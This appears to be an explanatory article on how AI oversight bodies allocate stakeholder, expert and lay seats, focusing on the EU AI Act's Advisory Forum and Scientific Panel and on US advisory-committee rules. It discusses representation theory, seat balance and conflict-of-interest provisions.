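# Stakeholder, expert and lay seats on AI oversight bodies

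## What distinguishes a stakeholder seat, an expert seat and a lay seat?

An AI oversight body is a board, panel or forum that advises a public authority on regulating artificial intelligence or shares in the authority's decisions. The law that creates such a body has to settle who sits on it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 created an Advisory Forum and a Scientific Panel. That same year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but the governor vetoed it. Several US federal proposals of 2023 would have set up a licensing agency, whose permission a company would need before developing or releasing a product.

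A stakeholder seat goes to someone who speaks for an organised interest, such as an AI developer, a trade association, a union or a campaign group. If the organisation is a non-profit that promotes rights, consumer interests or another public cause, the seat is also a civil-society seat. An expert seat goes to a specialist, in machine learning or computer security for example, who is asked for a personal judgement and not an employer's view. A lay seat goes to someone who has no professional or financial involvement in the AI industry and speaks for no organisation. Words like "independent" and "public" don't distinguish these seats, because each word fits more than one type of member.

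### Capacity and knowledge

Debates about membership often confuse the capacity in which a member sits with what the member knows about the field. A member sits either for an organisation or in a personal capacity, which means as an individual who takes instructions from no employer or organisation. Either kind of member may know a lot or a little about the field.

| | Specialist in the field | Not a specialist in the field |
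|---|---|---|
| **Speaks for an organisation** | An AI company's head of safety testing | A retail workers' union official |
| **Sits in a personal capacity** | A professor of machine learning | A retired head teacher who answered a public advertisement |

Both people in the top row hold stakeholder seats, whatever their expertise. The professor holds an expert seat and the head teacher a lay seat. A legislator who wants "ordinary people" on the board might mean people like the union official or people like the head teacher, and would get quite different members in each case. "Not a specialist" means not a specialist in this field, so a judge or an accountant can bring a good deal of skill to an AI board and still be a lay member.

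A lawyer from a digital-rights group is not a lay member, though she is often treated as the voice of the public on such boards. She speaks for an organisation, works on technology regulation for a living, and may know the statute better than anyone else in the room. Her group's opposition to the companies does not make her a lay member, because opposing them is her profession. She may well deserve a seat, but a legislature that gives her one is adding a stakeholder rather than an outsider.

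Patients are harder to place because the same patient could hold any of the three seats, depending on the terms of her appointment. Suppose a woman with diabetes sits on a board that oversees AI tools for diagnosis. If a patients' association nominates and instructs her, she holds a stakeholder seat. If she sits in a personal capacity, her seat could be lay or expert. She knows things about living with the disease, and with a false alarm, that the engineers do not, and US rules leave room to count that knowledge as expertise. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) states that committees needing technical expertise should include people with relevant "professional or personal qualifications and experience".

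Affected workers are also hard to classify. A data labeller who is paid to grade a model's answers works in the regulated field and so cannot be a lay member. A call-centre agent whose employer is bringing in an AI system does not work in the AI industry, so on a literal reading she qualifies, even though her wages depend on what the board decides. A statute with lay seats would have to specify whether people whose income is affected by AI have a "financial part" in the field.

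Cases like these have led some people to doubt the distinction. In *Stakeholder and Citizen Roles in Public Deliberation*, Kahane, Loptson and colleagues (2013) acknowledge that representatives of organisations are citizens too, and that ordinary citizens have stakes in an issue and belong to groups. They keep the distinction because governments use it constantly (Alberta runs separate consultations for stakeholders and for citizens) and because people take part differently when they represent an organisation. They drew on the literature and on a workshop with about two dozen researchers and practitioners in Canada and Australia. This is evidence of how practitioners find the categories useful, but it does not measure how much members' behaviour differs.

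### How EU and US rules sort members

European and American law already separate members by the capacity in which they serve. In the EU, the main text is the European Commission's *Establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016), or Decision C(2016) 3301. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its expert groups are standing committees that advise it on drafting and applying law. It has about 660 of these groups, with 460 sub-groups, according to the European Commission's *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*, which answered an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in 2024. The decision also covers similar advisory bodies created by the EU's legislators, except where the founding law sets its own rules. The decision divides members into five types.

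| Type | Who the member is | Must declare interests | Must join the Transparency Register | May receive a fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An individual in a personal capacity, acting independently and in the public interest | Yes | No | In exceptional cases |
| B | An individual who represents an interest that several stakeholders share | No | Yes | No |
| C | An organisation, such as a company, NGO, union, university or law firm | No | Yes | No |
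| D | A member state's national, regional or local authority | No | No | No |
| E | Another public body, such as an EU agency or an international organisation | No | No | No |

Type A corresponds to the expert seat, and Types B and C to the stakeholder seat. A Type B member is a named individual who represents a policy orientation shared by several organisations, rather than herself or any single organisation. In Type C, the organisation itself is the member and picks the person who attends, although the Commission may refuse a nominee it considers inappropriate and ask for another. Since universities count as organisations, a professor of computer science could in principle hold any of the three types of seat, and her title would not show which one she held.

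Only Type A applicants have to submit a declaration of interest, a written statement of ties that might affect their judgement. The European Commission defines a conflict of interest as an interest that may compromise a person's capacity to advise independently and in the public interest, or that others may reasonably perceive as doing so. Declaring a tie does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials, normally from the unit that manages the group, weigh the nature and size of the interest and how far it is likely to influence the person's advice. If they find a conflict, they can reject the application, appoint the person with restrictions (such as exclusion from drafting opinions or from certain votes), or, after consulting the stakeholders concerned, appoint the person as a Type B member instead.

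Under this last option, a tie to industry that bars someone from an independent seat can qualify her for a representative one. According to the decision, Type B and C members are exempt from declarations because they don't have to act independently and the interest they represent is already public. They must instead be on the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations and people who seek to influence its policy. If their registration is suspended, the Commission suspends them from the group, and after six months it expels them.

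The decision has no type for lay members. The retired head teacher could apply only under Type A. She would need "the expertise required", and whether she had it would depend on how officials had worded the call for applications. The decision also makes organisations responsible for sending representatives with a high level of expertise. The Commission therefore looks for expertise in nearly every member, and the types record only whom a member speaks for.

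US federal law makes a similar division in different terms. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most committees that give the executive branch outside advice, and it requires their membership to be fairly balanced in viewpoint. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) describes three categories of member. Ex officio members sit because of a federal post they hold. Special government employees are outsiders appointed, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365. They are expected to exercise their own best judgement on the government's behalf, free from conflicts of interest. Representatives are not government employees. They present the views of an outside body or a recognisable group, such as an industry sector, a union or the environmental movement, and ethics guidance accepts that they will bring a particular bias.

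The label determines which ethics rules apply to a member. Special government employees are subject to the federal conflict-of-interest statutes. They must file financial disclosure statements with their agency and negotiate a remedy if a conflict appears, but they are exempt from many of the limits on outside jobs and income that apply to regular officials. Representatives file no such statements, and agencies do not review them for conflicts. *Applicability of 18 U.S.C. § 219 to Representative Members*, an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, repeats a formula from a 1963 presidential memorandum: representatives "owe their loyalty to outside interests" and are not servants of the government. Because the rules for representatives are lighter, agencies also have an incentive to give that label to someone whose personal judgement they actually want.

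The US government reissued its regulations on advisory committees in December 2025. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a committee's charter must state which designations its members are likely to have. Agency heads must also guard against undue influence by the appointing authority or any special interest, so that the advice reflects the committee's "independent judgment". The committee as a whole is therefore expected to be independent, even where some members are openly partial. That can work if the partial members favor different sides, but it is harder to see how it works if most of them come from one side, which is why the requirement of balance matters so much in the American system.

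The US scheme has no separate lay category either. The head teacher would most naturally be classed as a special government employee, since she doesn't speak for a group. She would face the same disclosure duties as a professor, even though she is useful partly because she has nothing to disclose.

### Delegates, trustees and lay stakeholders

A member who represents a group must decide whether to follow its wishes or her own judgement when the two conflict. Political theorists have long debated this question for elected legislators. Hanna Pitkin, whose book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) set the terms of the modern debate, called it the mandate-independence controversy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, a delegate follows the expressed wishes of the people she represents, while a trustee follows her own understanding of the best course.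 Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, arguing that a representative owes his constituents his judgement and that Parliament is a single assembly deliberating for the whole nation, not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests".

Pitkin thought each side was partly right. A representative has to act with some independence, or she is only a messenger. But she cannot be persistently at odds with the people she represents and still claim to represent them.

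A nine-seat board filled with stakeholders is much like Burke's congress of ambassadors. In the EU scheme, a Type C member is close to a pure delegate, because the organisation holds the seat and can send someone else next time. A Type A member is a trustee for the public. A Type B member falls between the two, because several organisations share the interest and no single one can instruct the member.

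The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld has argued that the old opposition combines three separate questions: whether a representative aims at the good of all or of a part, whose judgement she relies on, and how far she responds to sanctions. Separating them is particularly helpful for understanding civil-society seats. A trade association's representative aims at the good of its members, follows the association's line and can lose her post for departing from it. The digital-rights lawyer would describe her aim as the good of everyone who uses the internet. But she too follows her organisation's line, and its managers can dismiss her, while the internet users she speaks for cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats non-governmental organisations as part of a wider political change in which unelected bodies increasingly speak and act for citizens. It also reports Wendy Salkin's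 account of how someone can become an informal representative simply because an audience treats her as one, for instance by inviting her to stand in for a group whose interests are at stake. Appointment to a board can work in much the same way, when officials choose a consumer group to speak for consumers who may never hear of the appointment.

Lay members fit the delegate model worst, because they have no constituency to instruct them, so they act as trustees. Their claim to stand for the public has to rest on what Pitkin called descriptive representation, the resemblance between a representative and the people she represents. A single appointee cannot resemble a whole population. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, Fung (2006) describes random selection from the general population as the best guarantee of that kind of resemblance.

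Fung's article also distinguishes lay from professional stakeholders, a distinction that cuts across the kinds of seat. They appear in its list of five ways to choose people for public participation, which are admitting anyone who turns up, recruiting from groups that seldom take part, drawing lots, engaging "lay stakeholders" and convening "professional stakeholders". Professional stakeholders are often public officials or paid representatives of organised interests. Lay stakeholders are unpaid citizens who care enough about an issue to give it their time, and they serve others with similar interests who don't take part. Members of school councils and neighbourhood association boards are typical lay stakeholders.

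A "lay stakeholder" in Fung's sense can hold a lay seat, even though a lay seat is by definition not a stakeholder seat, because the two classifications use different criteria. Fung classifies people by whether participation is their job. Eligibility for a lay seat depends on whether the person has a professional or financial part in the field and whether she speaks for an organisation. A mother who worries about what chatbots do to her children and joins a board on her own account is a lay stakeholder and could hold a lay seat. If she joins as the delegate of a parents' association, she holds a stakeholder seat, though she is still unpaid. The call-centre agent is also a lay stakeholder, and Fung's category is more informative in her case because it shows both that she is not a lobbyist and that she has something to lose.

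### Legitimacy, independence and technical competence

Any choice among these seats gives something up, and three criteria serve to compare the losses.

Legitimacy is the extent to which people who must live with a body's decisions have good reason to accept them, including people who would have decided otherwise. It depends partly on who took part in the decision and how they reached it.

A member is independent if she has no interests that could bias her judgement, or that a reasonable observer would suspect of biasing it. Regulated companies may threaten that independence, and their influence can end in capture, where a regulator's decisions favour the interests of those it regulates. The politicians or officials who appoint members may also threaten it.

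Technical competence is the ability to understand the systems under review well enough to judge claims about them, and above all to notice when one is wrong. A body can have enough technical competence even if some members lack it, as long as those members can question the ones who have it.

### Advice and approval

How much these distinctions matter depends on the body's authority. Fung ranks forms of participation by how much authority participants have. At the lowest level, people take part for their own education or out of civic duty. At the next, they influence officials indirectly, through public opinion. At the third, they give advice or are consulted, and officials agree to listen but keep the decision. At the fourth, they govern jointly with officials, and at the highest, they make the decisions themselves. Fung adds that a higher level is not necessarily better.

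An advisory body, whose opinions the deciding authority may ignore, is in the middle of that scale. The EU's expert groups are advisory. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission stressed that they take no binding decisions and that it is free to assess their views as it sees fit. A body with approval power ranks higher because it can stop a rule, guidance or a licence from taking effect by withholding consent.

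A seat on an advisory body gives a member early sight of the issues and a chance to persuade, and a good argument from one person can count for more than a poor one from eight. The EU rules protect that chance to some degree. Expert groups try to reach consensus and otherwise vote by simple majority, but members who voted against an opinion or abstained can have their reasons annexed to it, where the Commission will see them.

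When a board has approval power, both the votes and the threshold matter. If a board of *n* members needs *k* votes in favour to approve something, any *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it by withholding their votes. On a board of nine, blocking takes five members if approval needs five votes, four if it needs six, and one if it must be unanimous. Three industry representatives on that board, though a minority, could therefore stop a regulation with two allies under the five-vote rule, one under the six-vote rule, and none under unanimity. The same is true of three campaigners who want to stop a licence.

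Conflict-of-interest rules should reflect the difference. *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, held that the standard for committee members should depend on the committee's role and on the decision-maker's ability to discount or offset their bias. An official who reads advice from a chip manufacturer's representative knows its source and can allow for bias. If the same representative casts a deciding vote on a board with approval power, no official can discount that vote before it takes effect, so the case for exempting representatives from conflict checks is much weaker there.

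Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the balance rules in the US Federal Advisory Committee Act do not apply to a committee whose work is mainly operational, such as making or implementing government decisions. Legislators who give a board approval power and want a fair balance of views on it therefore have to write that balance into the founding statute.

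## Who sits on the EU's Advisory Forum, and whom do they speak for?

The AI Act created the Advisory Forum for stakeholders. It advises the European Commission and the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 174 members to the Forum, who sit alongside five permanent members. OpenAI and Google have seats, as do professors, digital-rights campaigners and a company that rates supply chains.

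### What Article 67 requires

The European Commission's *Article 67* sets out the Act's rules for the Forum. The Forum's members must be a balanced selection of stakeholders, including industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), civil society and academia. Membership must also balance commercial with non-commercial interests and, among commercial interests, SMEs with larger firms.

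Article 67 doesn't set seat numbers, and its requirements are hard to satisfy together. If the five named groups had equal shares, the three commercial ones would hold 60% of the seats. If commercial and non-commercial interests had equal shares, civil society and academia would have half the seats between them. The article requires a balance between small and large companies, but it has no matching rule for civil society and academia.

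The Act also uses "civil society" broadly. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, lists civil society "including the social partners" (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). In EU usage, that means trade unions and employers' organisations. An employers' federation could therefore count as civil society, although it exists to promote its members' commercial interests.

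The Commission must choose members "from amongst stakeholders with recognised expertise in the field of AI". A lay person such as the retired head teacher would not qualify, because she represents no organised interest and has no recognised expertise in AI. The retail workers' union official has a better chance if her union has worked on AI in shops and warehouses.

The call for applications narrowed the field further. It was open to experts from organisations with a proven track record in AI-related fields, according to ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025), a notice from a construction-research network. Under that wording, a private citizen would have needed to come from such an organisation, however well she knew the Act. The Forum may invite "experts and other stakeholders" to its meetings, so an outsider could attend as a guest but not as a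 member.

Five bodies have permanent seats. Two are EU agencies, the Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and the cybersecurity agency ENISA. The other three, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write European technical standards for products. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so much of the Act's practical effect depends on what the standards contain.

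The standards bodies seem to lean toward the Forum's business side. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 members of CEN and CENELEC's AI standards committee represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). The committee is separate from the Forum, and the figures don't show whose arguments prevailed in it. But they suggest that the standards bodies' AI work draws mainly on people from business, which matters to anyone who counts the permanent members as a public-interest counterweight.

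Members serve for two years. The article's wording on renewal is clumsy (a term "may be extended by up to no more than four years"), but the European Commission treats terms as renewable once, for a maximum of four years.

The Forum can only advise, and mostly only when asked. Under Article 67, the Board or the Commission can ask it for an opinion, a recommendation or other written advice, but the article does not provide for opinions on its own initiative. The Forum must also publish an annual report on its activities, where it could presumably record a concern nobody had asked about.

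Standards are the main area where the Commission must consult the Forum. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) cites Articles 40 and 41 of the Act, which require consultation when the Commission prepares a request for new standards and when it drafts common specifications, the rules it can write itself if suitable standards are missing. CEN and CENELEC, which write standards in response to these requests, will thus have a say in the Forum's advice on what the Commission should request.

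### How the Commission filled the seats

The call for applications ran from 17 July to 14 September 2025, according to *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025), a notice from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The call drew more than 700 applicants. Seven months after the deadline, the Commission had announced neither the results nor a date for the first meeting.

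On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individual researchers and advocates complained to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, in an open letter published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026). The signatories included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC, the European Disability Forum and the public-service unions' federation EPSU. They wrote that the Forum was the Act's only formal mechanism for gathering input from different kinds of stakeholders. Without it, they said, the AI Office and the AI Board discussed the Act's prohibitions and which systems count as high-risk mainly between themselves. Outsiders needed contacts, institutional knowledge and an office near Brussels to influence that discussion, and groups working with the people most affected by AI often lack these.

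A second complaint concerned the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. In *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi called the Forum's absence a missed opportunity to test the amendments. The discussion had instead been confined to "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives.

The signatories had an interest in the matter, and staff of at least two of them, ECNL and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, later joined the Forum. Even so, the timing supports their main point. An advisory body is most useful before the authority decides, and the Commission worked on guidelines and amendments in the first half of 2026 without one. Companies had no Forum either, but those that attended the Reality Checks had another way to reach the Commission.

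The European Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). On the same day, it appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, the Act's separate body of independent experts. Fewer than one in four applicants to the Forum got a seat. In choosing its members, the Commission also aimed for a balance of gender and geography and a range of expertise that included AI literacy, general-purpose AI and the sectors the Act covers.

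The Forum first met online on 19 June, as FRA (2026) had announced. When enforcement by the AI Office and national authorities began on 2 August, the Forum still had no chairs and no rules of procedure. It settled both at its second meeting, in Brussels on 16 November, fourteen months after applications closed.

### Organisations, individuals and delegates

Members' announcements suggest that the Forum includes both organisations and individuals, as the European Commission's general rules for expert groups allow. Before the Act existed, the Commission invited both to apply for an earlier AI group.

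Some members are organisations. Open Future (2026), a non-profit, announced that Zuzanna Warso had been appointed as its "representative", which implies that the seat belongs to the organisation. In Hungary, the Institute of the Information Society's *Our UNESCO Chair Among the European Commission’s AI Advisors* (2026) identifies the member as the UNESCO Chair on Digital Platforms for Learning Societies, a unit of a public-service university, rather than the professor who runs it.

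Other seats appear to belong to individuals. Politecnico di Milano's *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) presents the professor himself as the member. The Czech technology site Lupa.cz describes the 174 as "experts and organisations" in *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*.

The most confusing case is in Sweden, where Luleå University of Technology (2026) announced that it had "secured representation" in the Forum through Professor George Nikolakopoulos, whom it called an "individual expert member". He cannot fully be both the university's representative and an individual member. If he sits in a personal capacity, the general rules require him to submit a declaration of interest, and the university has no seat. If the university is the member, he speaks for it and doesn't have to submit one. Press offices aren't careful about this distinction, and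 a university probably has few firm positions on AI regulation for a professor to represent. The same ambiguity would be more serious for a professor whose laboratory depends on industry money.

Lukáš Benzl, who chairs the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, is the forum's only member from Czechia, according to Lupa.cz. He wrote on LinkedIn that he would represent the association's members and the Czech AI ecosystem. He wants European regulation to support innovation and competitiveness as well as safety and trust.

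Benzl is close to a pure delegate, and nothing in Article 67 conflicts with this. But he also promised to bring in the experience of public authorities, schools and research institutions. Schools that buy AI systems will sometimes want different rules from the companies that sell them, and as chair of a trade association, Benzl answers to its members. Lupa.cz went further, reporting that he would represent the Czech Republic, which already has a government representative on the AI Board.

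Companies describe their seats in similar terms. EcoVadis (2026), which sells sustainability ratings of suppliers, announced that it would "represent the interests of sustainable supply chain transparency". Such transparency may be a public cause, but it is also the company's product. EcoVadis added that the seat gave it a direct voice in turning the Act's text into technical requirements for software, presumably including the kind it builds. Its selection also shows that the Commission interprets AI expertise broadly enough for a firm to qualify by using AI heavily in some other business.

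The word "independent" in the Commission's announcement is misleading. The Commission expects the Forum to provide "independent technical expertise", and ALLAI (2026), a Dutch organisation whose president has a seat, repeated the phrase. Benzl and EcoVadis, however, have promised to represent an interest. Their advice may be expert, and it comes from outside the Commission, but it is not independent of the industry that the Act regulates.

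Many of the companies with the most to gain or lose from the Act are members. Lupa.cz lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face among the members that develop or distribute AI models. It also lists IBM, the chip designer Qualcomm, and the manufacturers Bosch and Philips. Trade associations also have seats, including DigitalEurope for the technology industry, BDI for German industry and ACEA for carmakers. A company that belongs to one of these associations may in effect be heard twice, under its own name and through the association. Campaign groups that belong to networks could gain in the same way, though they have fewer seats.

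### How many seats are non-commercial?

The Commission lists the members in its Register of Commission Expert Groups, but neither its press release nor its web page on the Forum divides the 174 seats into commercial and non-commercial ones. Critics use the count in ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (July 2026), which found that 36 members, or about 21%, represent organisations registered as non-profit. ECNL objected that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups focused on rights and the public interest, when the Act requires balance.

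The forum's non-commercial share may well be larger than that 21%. Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and universities count as non-commercial. A count of registered non-profits may leave out members such as the professors in Luleå and Milan and the UNESCO Chair in Hungary. For the non-commercial side to hold half of the 174 seats, universities and other public bodies would need 51 seats in addition to the 36 ECNL counted, which is possible in a forum with many academics. ECNL's figure alone therefore cannot show that the Commission broke Article 67.

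The figure could also overstate how many seats civil society holds. Trade associations are often legally non-profits because they don't distribute profits to their members, and ECNL does not explain how it classified them. If some of the 36 are associations of companies, fewer than a fifth of the seats belong to groups that promote a public cause.

Whether a fifth is too little for civil society depends on how one reads the article. If it calls for equal shares among five groups, each should have 20%, which is almost exactly what civil society has. If it calls for a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, a fifth could still be lawful if universities make up the difference, but that depends largely on whether academics counterbalance companies. An engineering professor has no product to sell, but she isn't there to argue for people whom an algorithm has refused a loan, and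 she might side with either camp on, for example, how much testing to demand of developers. ECNL's objection is strongest on this point, because the Act treats "non-commercial" as one interest although it covers people who have little in common except that they don't work for a company.

### Outnumbered and unpaid

Membership is voluntary and unpaid, according to CADE's notice of the call, and this affects members differently. When Google or Bosch sends someone to a meeting, the company pays that person's salary and can treat the time as a cost of dealing with regulation. A small campaign group has to cover the hours from a budget that a foundation may have granted for another project.

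In the April letter, the signatories described funding for civil society and many academic researchers as constrained and uncertain, and they wanted predictable timetables so they could plan budgets and staffing. They did not ask for fees, but they requested "concrete measures" to help civil society take part, without listing any.

The Commission's usual practice of refunding expenses would help only a little. The European Commission's *Expert Group of Providers of Political Advertising Services Terms of Reference* (2025) provides for travel and subsistence refunds but no pay for the work of members of that group, which was created in 2025. Refunds like these would not cover the week a member spends reading a draft standard. If the Forum's work grows, unpaid membership could make the real imbalance larger than the imbalance in seats, because some of the 36 will have to skip meetings that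 company staff attend.

The design still has considerable strengths. The Commission chose the members through a public call, which is a clear improvement on invited Reality Checks. It also assembled a range of practical knowledge that a panel of professors could not match. The Act's rules have to work in cars, medical equipment and hiring software, and people who build or buy such systems know where a requirement will be expensive or easy to evade. Companies have reasons to exaggerate the expense, but in a mixed forum a consumer group or rival firm can challenge them on the spot.

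The critics also value the Forum as a place where each side can learn what the others want, and their April letter called it a transparency measure for that reason. They object to the delay, the numbers and the working conditions, but they have not proposed replacing stakeholders with neutral experts or members of the public. ECNL took a seat and kept up its criticism, which suggests that it thinks having a fifth of the seats is better than having none.

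### Co-chairs, votes and sub-groups

The Forum's most visible safeguard of balance is its pair of co-chairs. Article 67 requires the Forum to elect them from among its members, using the same criteria of balance that apply to membership. The members elected them on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of CDT Europe, represents the non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes, chief operating officer of the Portuguese predictive-analytics company Starkdata, represents the commercial ones.

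Civil society thus holds one of the two co-chair posts with perhaps a fifth of the seats, and the commercial post did not go to one of the large model developers. CDT Europe had also signed the April letter, so one of the critics now helps to run the Forum. Lázaro Cabrera's position is awkward in principle. She works for an advocacy organisation but represents the whole non-commercial side, which includes professors who may disagree with her employer. She also shares responsibility for representing the views of the Forum as a whole, including its companies. She can hardly do all of this when members disagree, and Santos Nunes has the same difficulty on the commercial side.

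In July, ECNL said the Forum's fairness would depend partly on its voting rules, which were still an open question. The members adopted rules of procedure at the November meeting. The Commission describes them as a clear framework for decision-making, but its account does not give the voting threshold. If all 179 members vote, including the five permanent ones, a simple majority is 90, so the 36 non-profits would need 54 allies to carry an opinion and just as many to block one. Under a consensus rule, a single member, such as Amnesty or a carmaker, could hold up an opinion.

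Other Commission groups have used both methods. The group on political advertising adopts its opinions by consensus. The Commission's earlier AI group followed the usual rule for expert groups, under which a majority vote decides if consensus fails and dissenters can attach their reasons. For a body that only advises, the right to attach a dissent may protect a minority better than a high voting threshold, which might leave the Forum with bland opinions or none. The Commission can overlook a dissent, as it can the majority's opinion, but a well-argued dissent at least reaches the same officials.

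Much of the Forum's work will happen in smaller groups. If each of its 179 members spoke for two minutes, one round would take about six hours. Article 67 lets the Forum set up sub-groups on specific questions, and the Commission expects members to be active in them. The article applies its balance criteria to the Forum's membership and the choice of co-chairs but does not mention them for sub-groups. Unless the rules of procedure forbid it, a sub-group made up largely of volunteers from companies would not obviously break the Act.

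At the November meeting, the AI Office presented possible subjects for advice. Members then split into groups to discuss either AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, or AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Developers know how such products work and what they cost to change, while a disability organisation or consumer group is more likely to know what happens to people who come to depend on them. The advice on either subject will depend heavily on which members can spare staff for that sub-group.

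## How does the EU's Scientific Panel keep its experts independent?

The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel on the same day as the Forum, to help the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Panel can send the Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about one of these models. All 60 seats are for experts. Employees of AI providers cannot join, so OpenAI and Google, which have seats on the Forum, have none on the Panel. The rules leave officials to judge most weaker ties, such as research grants or shareholdings.

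### What the law requires of members

The AI Act's *Article 68* requires members to have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, and be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively". They may not seek or take instructions from anyone, including the Commission or an employer.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the Panel at 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, with no limit on renewals. A member can't send a colleague in her place, although an organisation with a seat on the Forum can. Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality and a commitment to act in the public interest. They also submit declarations of interest, which the Commission publishes with their CVs.

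The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests, and only if they lead the task as rapporteur or contribute to it. It also refunds travel. Members may start work on a qualified alert on their own initiative, but without pay. A professor with a university salary can probably afford this more easily than someone at a small research group. The Commission chooses who works on each task, after consulting the Panel's chair, and decides whose term to renew. A member who wants to be renewed therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the officials she advises.

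The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience, and proven scientific impact on AI research or the study of AI's effects. They also needed expertise in at least one of eight areas, which ranged from testing models to measuring the computing power used in training. The areas covered fundamental rights, discrimination and economic impact, so a lawyer or an economist could qualify.

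### The bar on employment and contracts

The regulation's central rule is that an expert must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during her term, "which could affect" her independence, impartiality and objectivity. It isn't clear whether the last clause applies only to contracts or also to employment. Either way, the rule allows some contracts with providers, and someone has to decide which.

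The call for applications left the qualification out. It required candidates to have no job or contract with a provider, both when they applied and during their term. Read literally, this would exclude anyone who pays for a ChatGPT subscription, since subscribers have a contract with OpenAI. It could also exclude many professors, because a university that publishes a language model might count as a provider. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model and releases it under their own name, even free of charge. The rule therefore needs some test of whether a tie matters, and the words "which could affect" provide a vague one.

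An earlier draft of the regulation was stricter about conflicts of interest. It barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider and included "absence of conflict of interest" in the selection criteria. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human-rights organisation, quoted both phrases in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). Neither is in the final regulation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, also reported significant changes to the rules on conflicts.

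ICCL pointed out that the draft contradicted itself. One provision required members to have no conflicts of interest, while under a recital, officials were to consider "possible conflicts" when they assigned tasks. ICCL wanted the Commission to amend the recital. The Commission instead kept the recital and dropped the requirement.

The two sides disagree about whether officials can manage conflicts of interest. ICCL argued in a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, that they cannot, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academic research to influence regulators indirectly. It also warned that providers would be able to overturn decisions in court if the Panel was not objectively impartial, citing a pharmaceuticals case that the EU's Court of Justice had decided that March. ICCL suggested that if the Commission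 could not find enough experts without conflicts, it should consider those with conflicts for the Forum.

Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, took the opposite view. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, wrote that the best people in the field often have ties to industry through research grants, testing contracts or policy work. He argued that this need not be a problem if enough members have no such ties and the Panel is impartial as a group.

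Zenner's argument is stronger for votes of the full Panel than for tasks given to small teams. When all 60 members vote on an alert, a few with ties to a company are unlikely to decide the result. But the Commission can give an individual task to a rapporteur and two contributors, and in a team of three, one member with a grant from the company under review matters a great deal. The Commission can avoid this by choosing three people without ties, but only if it knows what ties the members have.

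### Four kinds of tie

Applicants declare their ties on a standard form, and those who refuse to complete it cannot join. Four of its eight questions cover the previous five years, and another covers the interests of spouses, children and parents. According to the European Commission, a declared tie does not automatically bar an applicant, as in ordinary expert groups. But officials who find a conflict must reject the applicant or restrict her work. They can't move her to a representative seat instead, because the Panel has none.

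A university researcher with a grant from an AI company would probably be eligible, because the company usually signs the grant agreement with the university and not with her. A fellowship that the company paid her directly would be closer to a contract. She must declare both, because the form asks about support for the applicant or for "the research entity to which you belong". That wording could also require a law professor to declare a company's grant to the computer science department at the same university. A sensible official would disregard the law professor's entry and keep the grant-holder off tasks involving that company's models.

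An evaluator is a harder case. Suppose he works for an organisation that AI companies pay to test their models for dangerous abilities. The organisation holds the contracts, so on a literal reading he passes too. But if he founded the organisation and one company provides half its income, he depends on that company about as much as its own staff do. An official could reasonably decide that the company's contract "could affect" his independence. The form does not ask directly about an employer's customers, although a final question covers anything else that might seem to undermine independence.

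Excluding all such evaluators would leave the Panel with few outsiders who have tested the most capable models. Zenner thought that an effective Panel "necessarily requires" independent evaluators. The Act also increases the number of evaluators who have contracts with providers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies with very capable models must have outside experts test them.

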